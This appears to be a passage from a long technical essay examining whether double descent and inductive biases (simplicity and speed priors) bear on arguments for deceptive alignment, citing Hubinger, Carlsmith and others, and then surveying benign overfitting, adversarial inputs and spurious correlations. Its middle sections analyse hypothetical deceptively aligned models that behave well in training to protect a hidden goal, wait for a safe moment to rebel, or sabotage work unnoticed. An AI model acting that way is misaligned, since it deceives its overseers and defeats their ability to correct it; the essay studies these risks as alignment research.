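After pretraining, developers train a model further on selected examples (fine-tuning) and then usually with reinforcement learning. Most of the training meant to make a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests happens in these stages, where there is much less data than in pretraining.

The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) lists the fine-tuning data for a model with 120 billion parameters. The nine datasets contain about 116,000 examples and 712 million tokens in total:

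712 million ÷ 120 billion ≈ 0.006 tokens per parameter

This is about 3,500 times less than in V4-Pro's pretraining. At 2.9 bits per token, the examples contain about 2 billion bits, and at 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 432 billion. The model has enough capacity to fit the examples exactly, although it may not do so if training makes only a few passes over them or uses a low learning rate.

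Repetition also has a different effect at this stage. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares many passes over a few long, worked-out chains of reasoning with a single pass over more of them, at the same number of updates. Many passes gave better results. With Olmo3-7B, repeating 200 examples also caused less forgetting on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than a single pass over a larger set. So the overfitting that repetition causes in pretraining need not appear in fine-tuning. Because the comparison changes the number of passes and examples, it does not test whether larger models find simpler fits.

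Fine-tuning also changes the inductive bias because it starts from a trained network. In linear regression, gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point. Suppose pretraining has left two weights at (2, 0), and the only fine-tuning example has inputs (1, 1) and answer 4. The weights must now add up to 4, so gradient descent moves them to the nearest such pair, (3, 1). Training from zero would have given (2, 2), which has a smaller norm. Both models fit the example exactly, but on a new input (1, −1) the fine-tuned model predicts 2, as it did before fine-tuning, while the model trained from zero predicts 0.

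If large networks behave similarly, fine-tuning favours small changes to the pretrained model over the simplest model that fits the new examples. Premise 3 could then hold in fine-tuning while premise 2 failed. An experiment by Hernandez and colleagues shows how much the starting point can matter. They took a model damaged by training on repeated text and fine-tuned it on unrepeated Python code. It soon forgot the repeated text but still performed worse on Python than a model trained on the code from scratch, as if it had 1.6 times fewer parameters.

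### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a score called the reward determines which kinds of answer become more likely. DeepSeek fine-tunes separate models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, trains each by reinforcement learning, and then trains a single model to imitate them. NVIDIA uses reinforcement learning for reasoning, code, chat and safety, among other tasks.

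Tokens per parameter is a poor measure of how limited the data are here, because the model keeps producing new text as it changes. The number of prompts is a better measure, but it leaves out the information in the rewards. Imitating teacher models adds still more information, since they provide a training signal at every token, while a reward may be one number for a whole answer.

Reinforcement learning has no exact equivalent of fitting every label, but the closest is earning full reward on every training prompt. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. If all the answers score the same, the reward does not favour any of them. It therefore does not favour either of two models that earn full reward on every prompt for different reasons, much as training error does not favour either of two networks that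 have both reduced it to zero. Rewards can also be wrong, and a model with enough capacity could learn those errors just as it can learn wrong labels.

There is little direct evidence on whether this produces double descent. Researchers could test for it by training models of different sizes on the same prompts until their rewards stopped rising, then comparing them on new prompts. If performance fell and then recovered as model size increased, that would be a second descent in the stage where alignment training happens. Good results from a large model alone would not show this, because such a model usually also starts with better pretraining.

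## From simple models to inner optimizers and deceptive ones

Premise 4 of the 2019 argument is that simplicity favours inner optimizers and simple proxy goals. None of the double descent experiments tested for search procedures or goals inside a network, so they cannot support this premise directly. At most they could show that large networks tend towards simple solutions. The argument would still need a separate reason to expect optimizers among those solutions.

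### Why a search procedure might be simple

Hubinger's reason, in *Inductive biases stick around*, is that inner optimizers are "simple, compressed policies". Suppose a program must give directions in a town whose junctions form a 10 × 10 grid, with some streets closed. It could store a table of the next turn for every start and destination. At 2 bits per entry to pick one of four directions, the table's 100 × 99 = 9,900 entries take 19,800 bits. Or the program could store a map and search it for the shortest route. The map needs 180 bits, one for each stretch of street between neighbouring junctions, and the search code might need a few thousand more. In a 100 × 100 town, the table grows to about 200 million bits and the map to 19,800, while the code stays the same.

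But search is simpler here only because it is compared with a table. Another program might head towards the destination and turn left whenever the street ahead is closed. This rule is probably shorter than the search code, and it never compares routes. It fails in some dead ends, but it fits the training examples just as well if they contain none of these. A preference for simplicity therefore favours an inner optimizer only on tasks where no shorter rule of another kind fits the data.

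The claim about proxy goals in *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* has a similar limit. A network may need less machinery to detect red than to recognize a door, but if some of the training doors are blue, the goal of seeking red things fails on those doors, however simple it is.

John Maxwell compared the step from "compressible" to "optimizer" to expecting a cat to be a dog because both are mammals. Maxwell also suggested that the act of compressing may be what produces an agent. A network that has memorized the whole route table behaves exactly like the search program in that town, and in principle someone could compress it into the search program. But it contains no search, so it's useless in the next town. Maxwell still expected a preference for short descriptions to matter eventually, because an advanced system would have to remove redundancy from its own reasoning to stay competitive.

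Another commenter pointed out that search is compact in ordinary code because a loop stores its instructions once and runs them many times. A basic feedforward network uses each weight once per answer, so every pass through the loop needs its own copy of the weights. The longest trip in the 10 × 10 town covers at least 18 stretches of street. If one step of the search takes 1,000 parameters, the network needs at least 18,000, which at 2 bits each is longer than the table. Search could still be shorter in the larger town, because the table grows much faster. The copies are also hard to learn. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its own effect on the loss, so the network has to learn the same step separately for each copy.

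The commenter made an exception for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly to their own output. Transformers apply the same weights to every token, but in parallel, so within one pass they can't feed a result back through the same layer. Language models that write out their reasoning get around this limit, because they run the whole network again for each new token, with the text so far as input. The objection is therefore strong for the image networks in the double descent experiments but weaker for today's reasoning models.

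### Are simplicity and speed priors malign?

One of the two older arguments that the 2019 summary cited for deceptive alignment concerns the universal prior. Hubinger had outlined it three months earlier in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), crediting the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Many short programs consist of a simple goal and a powerful search procedure, and the shortest program that succeeds at a hard enough task may well be one of these. If being selected gives such a program a later chance to pursue its own goal, it will perform well in training in order to be selected. Designers would want few of the possible simple goals, so the shortest successful program is probably not aligned.

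This argument assumes a choice among all possible programs, with no limit on how long they run, but gradient descent adjusts one network of fixed size by small steps. Hubinger acknowledged in a footnote that the example "does not straightforwardly generalize to actual machine learning systems". Even a clear finding that large image networks tend to learn smooth or compressible functions would not show that the argument applies to gradient descent.

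The other argument concerns speed. A deceptive program has to spend time checking whether it is still in training, so a strong penalty on computation might eliminate it. Christiano's *Open question* (2018) asked whether this works for minimal circuits, the smallest arrangements of logic gates that perform a given task. Hubinger argued that it can fail:

1. Take a set of tasks such as "learn from these labelled pictures, then classify a new one". Assume that the smallest circuit for the whole set really does learn from the pictures instead of storing the answers.
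2. Assume that on at least one of the tasks, this learning produces a deceptive model.
3. Combine the tasks into a single task that begins by drawing one of them at random. A circuit's average score is the same as before, so the same circuit is still the smallest.
4. There is then a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

The proof rests on the idea that the fastest way to find a model does not necessarily produce the model that runs fastest. A small, quick learning procedure may settle for whichever model is easiest to specify, and so select for simplicity.

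One commenter noticed that the proof would work equally well for any behaviour other than deception, so the conclusion depends entirely on the two assumptions. Another, apparently Rohin Shah, doubted the assumption that the circuit would learn. People use machine learning when they cannot write the answer down directly, but selecting for speed would remove the learning and keep its result. Hubinger replied that storing answers takes more gates as the number of tasks grows, while a learning procedure stays the same size. The commenter accepted that learning would eventually do better than a plain table of answers, but still expected good direct rules to beat learning.

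Both arguments are about idealized priors, so double descent is relevant to them only if it shows that real training resembles those priors. In 2019 Hubinger read it as evidence for both a simplicity prior and a speed prior, but by 2022 was citing a double descent curve as evidence that a speed prior generalizes badly.

### The simplest goal that works

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gave a fuller argument from simplicity. It assumes low path dependence and training so demanding that a model must fully understand what the designers want. Three kinds of model could then perform perfectly:

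| Kind of model | Its goal | Why it performs well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The training objective itself | Its goal directly requires good performance |
| Corrigibly aligned | Whatever the designers turn out to want | It works out what they want and does it |
| Deceptively aligned | Any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins | Good behaviour now protects that goal for later |

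Hubinger treats each model as made up of a picture of the world, a search procedure and a goal. All three kinds of model need about the same picture and procedure, so they differ in complexity mainly through the goal. An internally aligned model has to specify the entire training objective, while a deceptive one can have the simplest possible long-term goal, which stays as simple however complicated the training objective becomes.

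In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated how many parameters a deceptive model would save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes at most a million parameters, one millionth of the network. Even this overstates the saving, because a deceptive model also needs a concept of what the designers want in order to imitate it. An aligned model needs extra parameters only to make that concept its goal. If the network has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits can point to any one of them, so at one bit per parameter the saving is about 50 parameters.

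Carlsmith regards this saving as tiny, and it is tiny as a share of the network. But if each added bit halved a model's probability, as it does under the universal prior, a 50-bit advantage would mean odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about a million billion to 1. Whether the saving is negligible or overwhelming therefore depends on how strongly training responds to description length. Hubinger expressed the gap in bits and called its size unclear. He said 10 bits might be easy to overcome, while 10,000 might require a fundamental change to training. A double descent curve could at best indicate the direction of a bias, not its strength, and only if test error tracks simplicity.

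Carlsmith doubted another implication of the argument. If training selected strongly for simple goals and the path it took did not matter, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with whatever long-term goal was simplest, even maximizing hydrogen. In most accounts of deceptive alignment, however, the model's goals have some connection to its training. Carlsmith also questioned the assumption that only the goals differ, since the extra reasoning required for deception may need its own parameters.

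### Speed as a defence

*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) introduced the term "speed prior" for one computable prior. Alignment writers use it for almost any bias towards less computation, which a commenter on the review *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) found confusing. The review notes that "fastest" has no single meaning. For one pattern-recognition problem, the best program takes on the order of N log N steps on a Turing machine with one tape, but on the order of N steps on a machine with two. A speed prior can also count total operations or sequential steps, and it can penalize the slowest case or the average.

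A bias towards speed should disfavour deception because an aligned model can act on its goal directly, while a deceptive one must first reason that collecting gold coins in the long run requires satisfying the training objective now. Carlsmith imagined a network with 1,000 layers that takes fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input. If the extra reasoning takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. Carlsmith compared this with the saving of at most 0.0001% of the parameters and guessed that the extra computation would matter more. Checking for a safe moment to rebel, or sabotaging work without getting caught, would take more computation still. But Carlsmith also thought that both effects could be too small to matter amid the noise of an ordinary training run, and that a model might do some of the reasoning in parallel with other work.

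*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), an anonymous post that grew out of conversations with Hubinger, compares honest and deceptive programs using an exchange rate between program length and running time. The honest program stores a good approximation of the designers' objective. The deceptive one stores only a very simple goal and works out everything else on each run, so it is shorter but slower. Using Carlsmith's rough figures of 50 extra bits for the honest program and ten extra steps for the deceptive one, training favours the honest program if it penalises one extra step more than five extra bits. The post doesn't measure the real exchange rate. It relies on the intuition that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than rediscovering it, since any search has to consider several candidates. A memory that persists between runs would weaken the defence,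 because the deceptive program could then do its reasoning once and store the conclusion.

Hubinger agreed that speed offered "some real hope" but called a speed prior uncompetitive, meaning that developers who used one would get worse models than those who didn't. Part of the case was that developers build bigger models precisely to get more computation, which lets a model use a simpler algorithm that generalizes better. The main empirical evidence was the curve for translation models from Nakkiran and colleagues. The argument has five steps:

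1. A speed prior selects the model that fits the training data with the least computation.
2. That model is the smallest network that fits the data exactly.
3. On the translation curve, this network has the worst test loss.
4. Models selected for speed therefore generalize badly, because real-world data follow a simplicity prior, not a speed prior.
5. Developers who want better generalization will move away from speed and towards simplicity, which favours deception.

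Critics disputed whether width measures speed and whether exact fits are relevant to current models. The other objections, about description length, noise and regularization, are inferences from the experiments, not published replies to Hubinger.

### Width, depth and computation per answer

The translation experiment varied the embedding dimension and kept the number of layers at six. Most weight matrices in a Transformer gain both rows and columns as the embedding dimension grows, so doubling it roughly quadruples the parameters and the arithmetic per token. The narrower networks therefore perform fewer operations in total, but a token still passes through six layers, and the operations within a layer can largely run in parallel.

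Hubinger had made a similar argument a few months earlier in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), citing double descent in general, of the kind seen in image models, as evidence. A commenter objected that these experiments vary width and leave speed largely unchanged, since networks of the same depth take about the same time. The objection holds if speed means the number of sequential steps, but wider networks do more total arithmetic.

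The distinction matters because deception, as the talk describes it, adds a couple of reasoning steps. If these have to happen in sequence, the natural thing to penalize is depth. The *Musings* post concedes that the double descent objection does not seem to apply to depth. It cites scaling studies in which networks with very different ratios of width to depth performed equally well, which suggests that developers could penalize depth heavily with little loss of performance. The talk does not mention this concession.

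Limiting a network's size caps how much it can compute on each input but does not penalize using that capacity. An ordinary Transformer performs the same arithmetic on each token whether it uses that arithmetic for the task or for a deceptive plan. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022), a post that Hubinger mentored, argues that a deceptive program can therefore use whatever capacity is left over on easy inputs. It argues for an average-case speed prior instead, which penalizes computation on every input. For example, a designer could attach outputs to the middle layers of a network and reward it for answering early.

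The translation curve does not test such a prior. Hubinger told the audience that an average-case version was one plausible way to avoid deception, but did not claim that it would generalize well. It might also still allow deception on inputs that need long reasoning.

### Speed or description length?

A narrower network also has fewer parameters to store. At 16 bits per parameter, a network with 10 million parameters takes 160 million bits, and one with 40 million takes 640 million. The smallest network that fits the data is therefore both the fastest by total arithmetic and the shortest by raw file size. If its bad test loss is evidence against a speed prior, it is equally evidence against a prior that favours few parameters.

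Hubinger partly recognized this in *Musings*, which describes the number of logic gates in a circuit as a type of description length. The larger networks may be simpler once compressed, in which case raw file size is the wrong measure. But the translation curve plots only loss against size, so a reader has to assume that the larger networks are simpler before concluding from the curve that simplicity generalizes and speed doesn't.

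An experiment could separate the two by changing the architecture in other ways:

| Change to the network | Stored parameters | Arithmetic per token | Sequential steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | More | More | Same |
| More layers, each with its own weights | More | More | More |
| The same layer applied more times | Same | More | More |
| More experts, with the same number active | More | About the same | Same |

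The last row describes mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If test loss near the threshold depended on the number of stored parameters and hardly at all on the amount of computation, the peak would have little to do with speed. Repeating one layer more often would test the reverse case, because it adds computation without adding parameters. The original translation experiment made only the change in the top row.

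### Must a speed prior fit every example?

Hubinger describes the smallest network that fits the training data exactly as the "maximum a posteriori" choice, the one with the highest posterior probability. The most probable network is guaranteed to fit exactly only if the likelihood rules out every error, which means assuming the data contain no noise. Translation data do not meet this assumption, because most sentences have several good translations and the training set usually records only one.

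If the likelihood allows for noise, a speed prior weighs misfit against computation. In this invented example, the network with the lowest total wins:

| Network | Misfit | Computation penalty | Total | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 90 | 5 | 95 | 30% |
| Small | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Just large enough to fit exactly | 0 | 60 | 60 | 35% |
| Very large | 0 | 240 | 240 | 15% |

The prior selects the small network and avoids the peak. If we halve the penalty, the totals become 92.5, 45, 30 and 120, and the prior selects the network at the peak. It never selects the very large network at any penalty strength, because that network fits no better than the one at the threshold and incurs a larger penalty. Hubinger is therefore right that a pure speed prior gives up the second descent. But this may raise test error only by the gap between the lowest points on either side of the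 peak, rather than by the height of the peak.

Real training would not use a pure speed prior. The anonymous post argues that neural networks already have a simplicity prior, so designers can only add some pressure for speed to it. In reply to the double descent objection, the post's author suggests that moderate pressure would do little harm to performance and would leave more of a fixed budget for training examples. The translation experiment did not vary the strength of this pressure, so it cannot show what level would be too high.

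### Regularization and models that do not fit their data

A well-tuned penalty on large weights can remove the peak in linear regression and nearly removed it in image networks. Those tests did not include the translation models. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' data-limited language models, whose test loss fell steadily with size once the group had tuned weight decay.

On a curve like that, the smallest network that fits its data does better than smaller networks and worse than larger ones, so it isn't uniquely bad. Limiting size still reduces performance, so Hubinger's point that developers build bigger models because they work better holds. But that point rests on the ordinary benefits of scale, which don't depend on double descent.

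Carlsmith adds Shah's point that current models do not fit their training data. By the rough figures in the previous section, a network would need about 27 trillion parameters to memorize V4-Pro's training text, about 17 times as many as V4-Pro has. Even under a speed prior, fitting this dataset exactly would require a far larger and slower model than the one DeepSeek built. A developer who wanted a somewhat faster model would move further away from the interpolation threshold.

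### Is the world simple or fast?

Step 4 also has support that does not depend on the curve. Pure speed priors favour lookup tables, which answer quickly but are useless for inputs they have not stored. *Musings* gives the example of perfect spheres bouncing in a box. If distant spheres never meet during training, a speed prior favours a model that saves time by checking for collisions only between neighbours, and that model's predictions fail once the spheres mix. A simplicity prior would favour one rule for every pair. The post also argues that the physical world seems to follow laws that are short rather than fast to compute, since quantum mechanics is compact to write down but very slow to simulate.

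The same post replies to both points. More varied training data would include distant collisions, so even a speed prior would have to handle them. Fundamental physics may be simple, but many things people want to predict, including other people, result from selection for energy efficiency. Human brains have plenty of memory and slow serial computation, which makes facts easy to store and long chains of reasoning slow. They generalize well despite this apparent bias towards speed.

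*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* accepts that the smallest adequate network might be at the interpolation threshold and proposes testing models on other distributions during training. A commenter doubted this would be enough, because if a speed prior mostly produces lookup tables, the models that pass an extra test will mostly be lookup tables with a few more entries. This is a better objection to strong speed priors than the one based on the translation curve, because it applies whether or not there is a double descent peak.

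The prediction in step 5, that developers would move away from speed, is only partly right so far. Reasoning models spend much more computation on an answer by writing long chains of thought. However, V4-Pro uses only about 3% of its parameters for each token, which saves arithmetic but makes the file much larger. One commenter on the talk had expected some pressure towards speed to remain, since computation is always scarce and a faster model can do more with the same amount. Developers seem to save computation wherever doing so reduces performance only a little. Whether that is enough to disfavour deception depends on how many steps count as much as one bit, which is unknown.

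### "A piece of evidence about the problem"

After the talk, someone asked whether Hubinger would be more optimistic about speed priors if double descent turned out to be irrelevant or easy to eliminate. Hubinger replied that double descent is "a piece of evidence about the problem", not the problem itself. Removing the peak would not necessarily change what Hubinger took to be the underlying fact, that speed generalizes badly. Experiments on double descent could still change Hubinger's mind by revealing something new about inductive biases, and Hubinger suggested the prediction about adding models in order of simplicity as one possible test.

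The reply is right that removing the peak with weight decay does not bias a network towards fast algorithms, or make a deceptive model slower or more complex. But the curve may still give no reason to prefer Hubinger's explanation. If the peak comes from fitting noise with too few free directions, as it does in linear regression, it would appear whether the world favours simple programs or fast ones.

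Hubinger would still have other reasons to distrust speed priors. Lookup tables generalize badly, and the argument about minimal circuits suggests that a fast learning procedure may itself select for simplicity. Hubinger gave both reasons in *Musings*, where double descent was one objection among several. Hubinger ended that post undecided, leaning towards scepticism that speed priors alone could solve the problem but expecting that a move towards speed would probably make models safer.

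## Benign overfitting and what "harmless" covers

Double descent describes how test error changes across a series of models, while benign overfitting describes a single model that fits noisy training data exactly and still has an average test error close to the lowest possible. Neither implies the other. Test error can fall from a high peak during a second descent and still be far above the lowest possible level. And finding one model that overfits benignly does not show whether a slightly smaller model would have been worse.

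Nakkiran's regression formula shows that a model can be nearly useless even when noise does it almost no harm. If inputs vary equally in all directions, and a model has 10,000 weights and 1,000 data points, fitting the noise adds only about 0.11 times the noise variance to its test error. But the model still has 90% of the error it would make by always predicting zero.

Some writers use "benign overfitting" more loosely. Wilson applies it to any model that can fit pure noise but generalizes well on structured data. In an experiment Wilson describes, a Gaussian process (a standard statistical method for learning functions) exactly fitted CIFAR-10 with some of the labels altered. Its predictions on new images were reasonable but got steadily worse as more labels were altered. Under the stricter definition, overfitting that steadily worsens predictions in this way is not benign.

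### Hiding noise in weak directions

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution overfits benignly. In their setting, each answer is a linear function of the input plus noise of variance σ², and there are more weights than the n training examples. The inputs vary by different amounts in different directions, with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on. After setting aside the k strongest directions, the group measured how many remain in two ways, which they called effective ranks:

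r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

If the remaining variances are equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. Uneven variances give lower values. For variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, r is 2 and R is about 2.7.

The rank r marks the boundary between strong and weak directions. It lies at k\*, the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. The rank R then determines how much damage the noise does. If k\* is a small enough fraction of n, the noise raises the expected test error by an amount within constant factors of

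σ² × (k\*/n + n/R_{k\*})

The k\*/n term is the ordinary error from estimating k\* weights from n examples. The other term is the error from noise that ends up in the weak directions, and it is small when R is much larger than n. The sum of the variances must also be small compared with n, or the minimum-norm solution may fail to recover the true pattern. The example with 10,000 equal directions does not meet this condition.

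Suppose there are 100 training examples, five directions with variance 1 and 10,000 directions with variance 0.001. The variances add up to 15, and both effective ranks of the low-variance directions are 10,000. If we ignore the constants, the noise adds 5/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.06 times its own variance to the expected test error.

A smaller case shows where the noise goes. Suppose the right answer is 1 for every photograph. Each photograph has a strong feature equal to 1 and a faint watermark, which is one of 1,000 equally common weak features and has the value 0.1. Ten training photographs have ten different watermarks. Nine have the label 1, and one has the wrong label, −1. The minimum-norm solution gives the strong feature the weight

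w = (9 − 1) / (10 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.8

and makes up the difference with the watermarks. The weight is about 2 for each watermark on a correctly labelled photograph and about −18 for the one on the mislabelled photograph. The fit is exact, since 0.8 + 0.1 × 2 = 1 and 0.8 − 0.1 × 18 = −1. For a new photograph with an unfamiliar watermark, the model predicts 0.8, which has the right sign. It gets the sign wrong only if the new photograph has the mislabelled one's watermark, which happens once in 1,000 cases.

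These inputs break some of the theorem's technical assumptions, but the same two sources of error appear. The strong feature's weight averages the noise over n labels, which adds about σ²/n to the error. A new photograph also has probability n/1,000 of sharing a watermark with a training photograph, and the model's prediction then includes all the noise in that training photograph's label.

The conditions for benign overfitting can be narrow. If a fixed distribution has infinitely many directions and its variances fall as 1/(k^α ln^β(k+1)), overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, which means the variances fall barely fast enough to have a finite sum. Many more patterns of variance allow benign overfitting if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that their results do not directly apply to deep networks. Even the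 linear approximation for very wide networks breaks one of their assumptions, because its features do not have independent components.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by what happens to their test error as the number of noisy training examples grows without limit.

| Type | Test error with unlimited data | Examples |
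|---|---|---|
| Benign | The best possible | Ridge-penalized kernel regression; certain averages of nearby labels |
| Tempered | Worse than the best possible, but finite and better than chance | Copying the label of the nearest training example |
| Catastrophic | Infinite, or no better than chance | Models at the double descent peak |

Kernel regression is linear regression on a large, often infinite, set of features. The group found that if the variances of these features fall as 1/i^α, with α greater than 1, the test error of an exact fit approaches ασ² as the training set grows, where σ² is the error of a perfect predictor. With α = 1.1, the limit is 10% above the error of a perfect predictor. For the common Laplace kernel on d-dimensional data, α is 1 + 1/d, so tempered overfitting can be nearly benign when d is large.

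Ordinary networks trained to an exact fit were tempered. The group trained a wide ResNet to separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles, with various shares of the labels flipped. With more data, test error fell to a level above zero, which was higher when more labels were flipped. Across the group's classification experiments, each extra percentage point of wrong labels eventually added about one point of test error. On a dataset of house numbers, networks came close to benign behaviour when training was stopped at the best moment, but they had not fitted the wrong labels. The group used datasets of at most moderate size and left open whether large-scale training behaves the same way.

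These findings do not contradict the theorem. Much of the work on benign overfitting lets the number of dimensions grow with the number of examples, while Mallinar's group kept the task fixed and added data. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) cites a result on two-layer networks trained with randomly flipped labels. Overfitting was tempered in one dimension and benign when the dimension exceeded roughly n² log n, where n is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is about seven million dimensions.

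Karhadkar and colleagues also proved that, for a certain range of smoothness measures, fits close to the smoothest possible keep a positive excess error in any fixed dimension, no matter how much data there is. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label must stay wrong for some distance around it. Doubling the data roughly halves the volume of each of these neighbourhoods but doubles their number, so their total volume does not shrink. The bias towards smoothness that Belkin's group favoured may well help, but it cannot make label noise harmless in this setting.

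An exact fit in a few dimensions is benign only if its predictions spike narrowly to match each wrong label and return to the right answer very close by. Random test inputs rarely land on a spike, but someone looking for mistakes can choose inputs that do.

### Inputs chosen to cause mistakes

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change chosen to make a model fail. In the watermark example, adding the mislabelled photograph's watermark to any new photograph moves the prediction from 0.8 to −1. The change is a tenth the size of the strong feature, and it makes the model err on almost every photograph, although the model errs on only one in 1,000 unaltered ones.

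Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a general version for classifiers. Suppose the data fall into ten equally common clusters of radius ρ, each containing a single class, and 1% of the training labels are flipped at random. By their formula, about 5,300 training examples are enough to be 95% sure that every cluster contains a mislabelled one. Any classifier that fits every training label is wrong at those points. Every other input in a cluster lies within 2ρ of a mislabelled example, so an attacker who can move inputs that far can make the classifier fail on all of them. These changes are subtle only if the clusters are tight.

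The group tested this by taking one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 from MNIST and adding random pixel noise to produce 4,000 training images. They flipped some labels and trained a small network until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. When there was enough pixel noise to make memorization possible, ordinary test error stayed near zero over a range of label noise while adversarial error jumped. The successful attacks clustered around mislabelled training images. Far fewer attacks worked early in training, when the network had learned the correctly labelled images but not the wrong labels.

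They also gave random labels to 15% of the full MNIST training set. An ordinary network fitted every label. A network trained on adversarial inputs, a standard defence, misclassified 997 training examples, of which 994 had random labels. This only partly supports the link between robustness and not fitting noise. If they used the standard 60,000 training images, about 8,100 labels were wrong, and the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly 7,000 of them.

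Sanyal's group found that removing label noise is not enough to make networks robust to adversarial examples, and that ordinary training also produces decision boundaries too simple to stay far enough from the data. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the group's theorem but reports that naturally occurring label errors do less damage than uniformly random ones.

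Later work makes it harder to attribute adversarial vulnerability to a poor choice of exact fit. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that a model can overfit benignly by the usual measure while its adversarial error grows very large, even when the true function is robust. Earlier researchers had proved that, for smooth functions, methods that fit their data exactly can improve with more data as fast as any other method on ordinary inputs. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) proved that no such method can do so on adversarial inputs.

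The extra error in their result depends on the largest label error among the training points within the attacker's reach. More data puts more points within reach, so the largest error tends to grow. Among ten errors drawn from a standard normal distribution, the largest is typically about 1.9 in size, and among 1,000 it is about 3.4. Collecting more data can therefore make an exactly fitting method less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size.

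Some results for classification are more favourable. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that linear classifiers trained on adversarial inputs can have nearly the lowest possible error both with and without attacks. The proof assumes moderate attacks and a particular kind of data. Whether an exact fit is fragile therefore depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and can't be determined from low average error alone.

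### Rare groups

A model can fail on an uncommon kind of input without any attacker. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond men were rare in the training data, so gender was a useful but unreliable clue. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset that mostly shows water birds against water and land birds against land. They gave each combination, such as blond men or water birds on land, equal weight in the loss and recorded the error on the worst-performing one.

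| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, overparameterized models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell on both datasets as the models got larger, so someone who selected models by average error alone would have chosen the ones that failed most often on the rare groups.

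The researchers explained this by counting the examples a model would have to memorize. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, a misleading clue agreed with the label in 90% of cases, and the genuine evidence was much noisier. A model that follows the clue has to memorize the 300 exceptions. By a rough calculation from the noise levels, a model that follows the genuine evidence would misjudge about 16% of all examples and have to memorize around 480. Memorizing an example takes large weights, so the minimum-norm solution follows the clue. When the researchers balanced the data, the clue had 1,500 exceptions, and large models did better on the worst group than small ones.

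Counting the groups equally helped small models because a model too small to memorize the exceptions then has a high training loss if it relies on the clue. Large models can reach zero training error with or without this weighting, and in the linear theory the weighting does not change which exact fit they reach. Without the weighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

Removing examples from the common combinations until all were equally frequent worked better, though it left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small network trained on the full dataset. So a larger network does harm when the data is imbalanced. A linear model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows a similar switch. When the clue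 agrees with the label 90% of the time, the model's behaviour changes once the clue's signal is more than 1.25 times as strong as the genuine one.

### Changed environments

A hospital's scanner may leave marks on its X-rays that correlate with a disease there but not elsewhere. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) studied linear classifiers trained on data from two environments, such as two hospitals. Each input contains a core signal, which always indicates the right label, and a spurious signal multiplied by a number θ that depends on the environment. They measured a classifier by its highest error for any θ between −1 and 1.

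Suppose the core signal contributes 1 to the correct answer's score and the spurious signal contributes 2θ. The score is 3 in an environment with θ = 1 and 1 in an environment with θ = 0, so the classifier is usually right in both. At θ = −1 the score is −1, and the classifier is usually wrong.

They proved that, for suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, three statements hold together, each with probability of at least 99%:

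- An exact fit to the training data is possible.
- Any method that classifies every training example correctly, with any fixed positive margin, has a worst-environment error of at least one half.
- Another method, which does not insist on fitting the data, achieves a worst-environment error as low as desired.

In this setting, there is an exact fit that ignores the spurious signal, but with so many dimensions, no method can tell it apart from the other exact fits using the training data alone.

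The successful method trains one classifier per environment on half the data. It then uses the other half to choose two weights for combining the classifiers, and requires the combination to treat both environments alike. With only two weights to adjust, the method cannot memorize the dataset at this stage, so the requirement has a real effect. In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, several established techniques for ignoring spurious signals helped in low dimensions but did little better than ordinary training once the models could fit all the data.

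The same pattern appeared on Waterbirds. The researchers added a penalty for missing one class more often on one background than on the other. The penalty worked only until the classifier had about 1,000 features and could fit the training set. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap by about 20% on average at every size.

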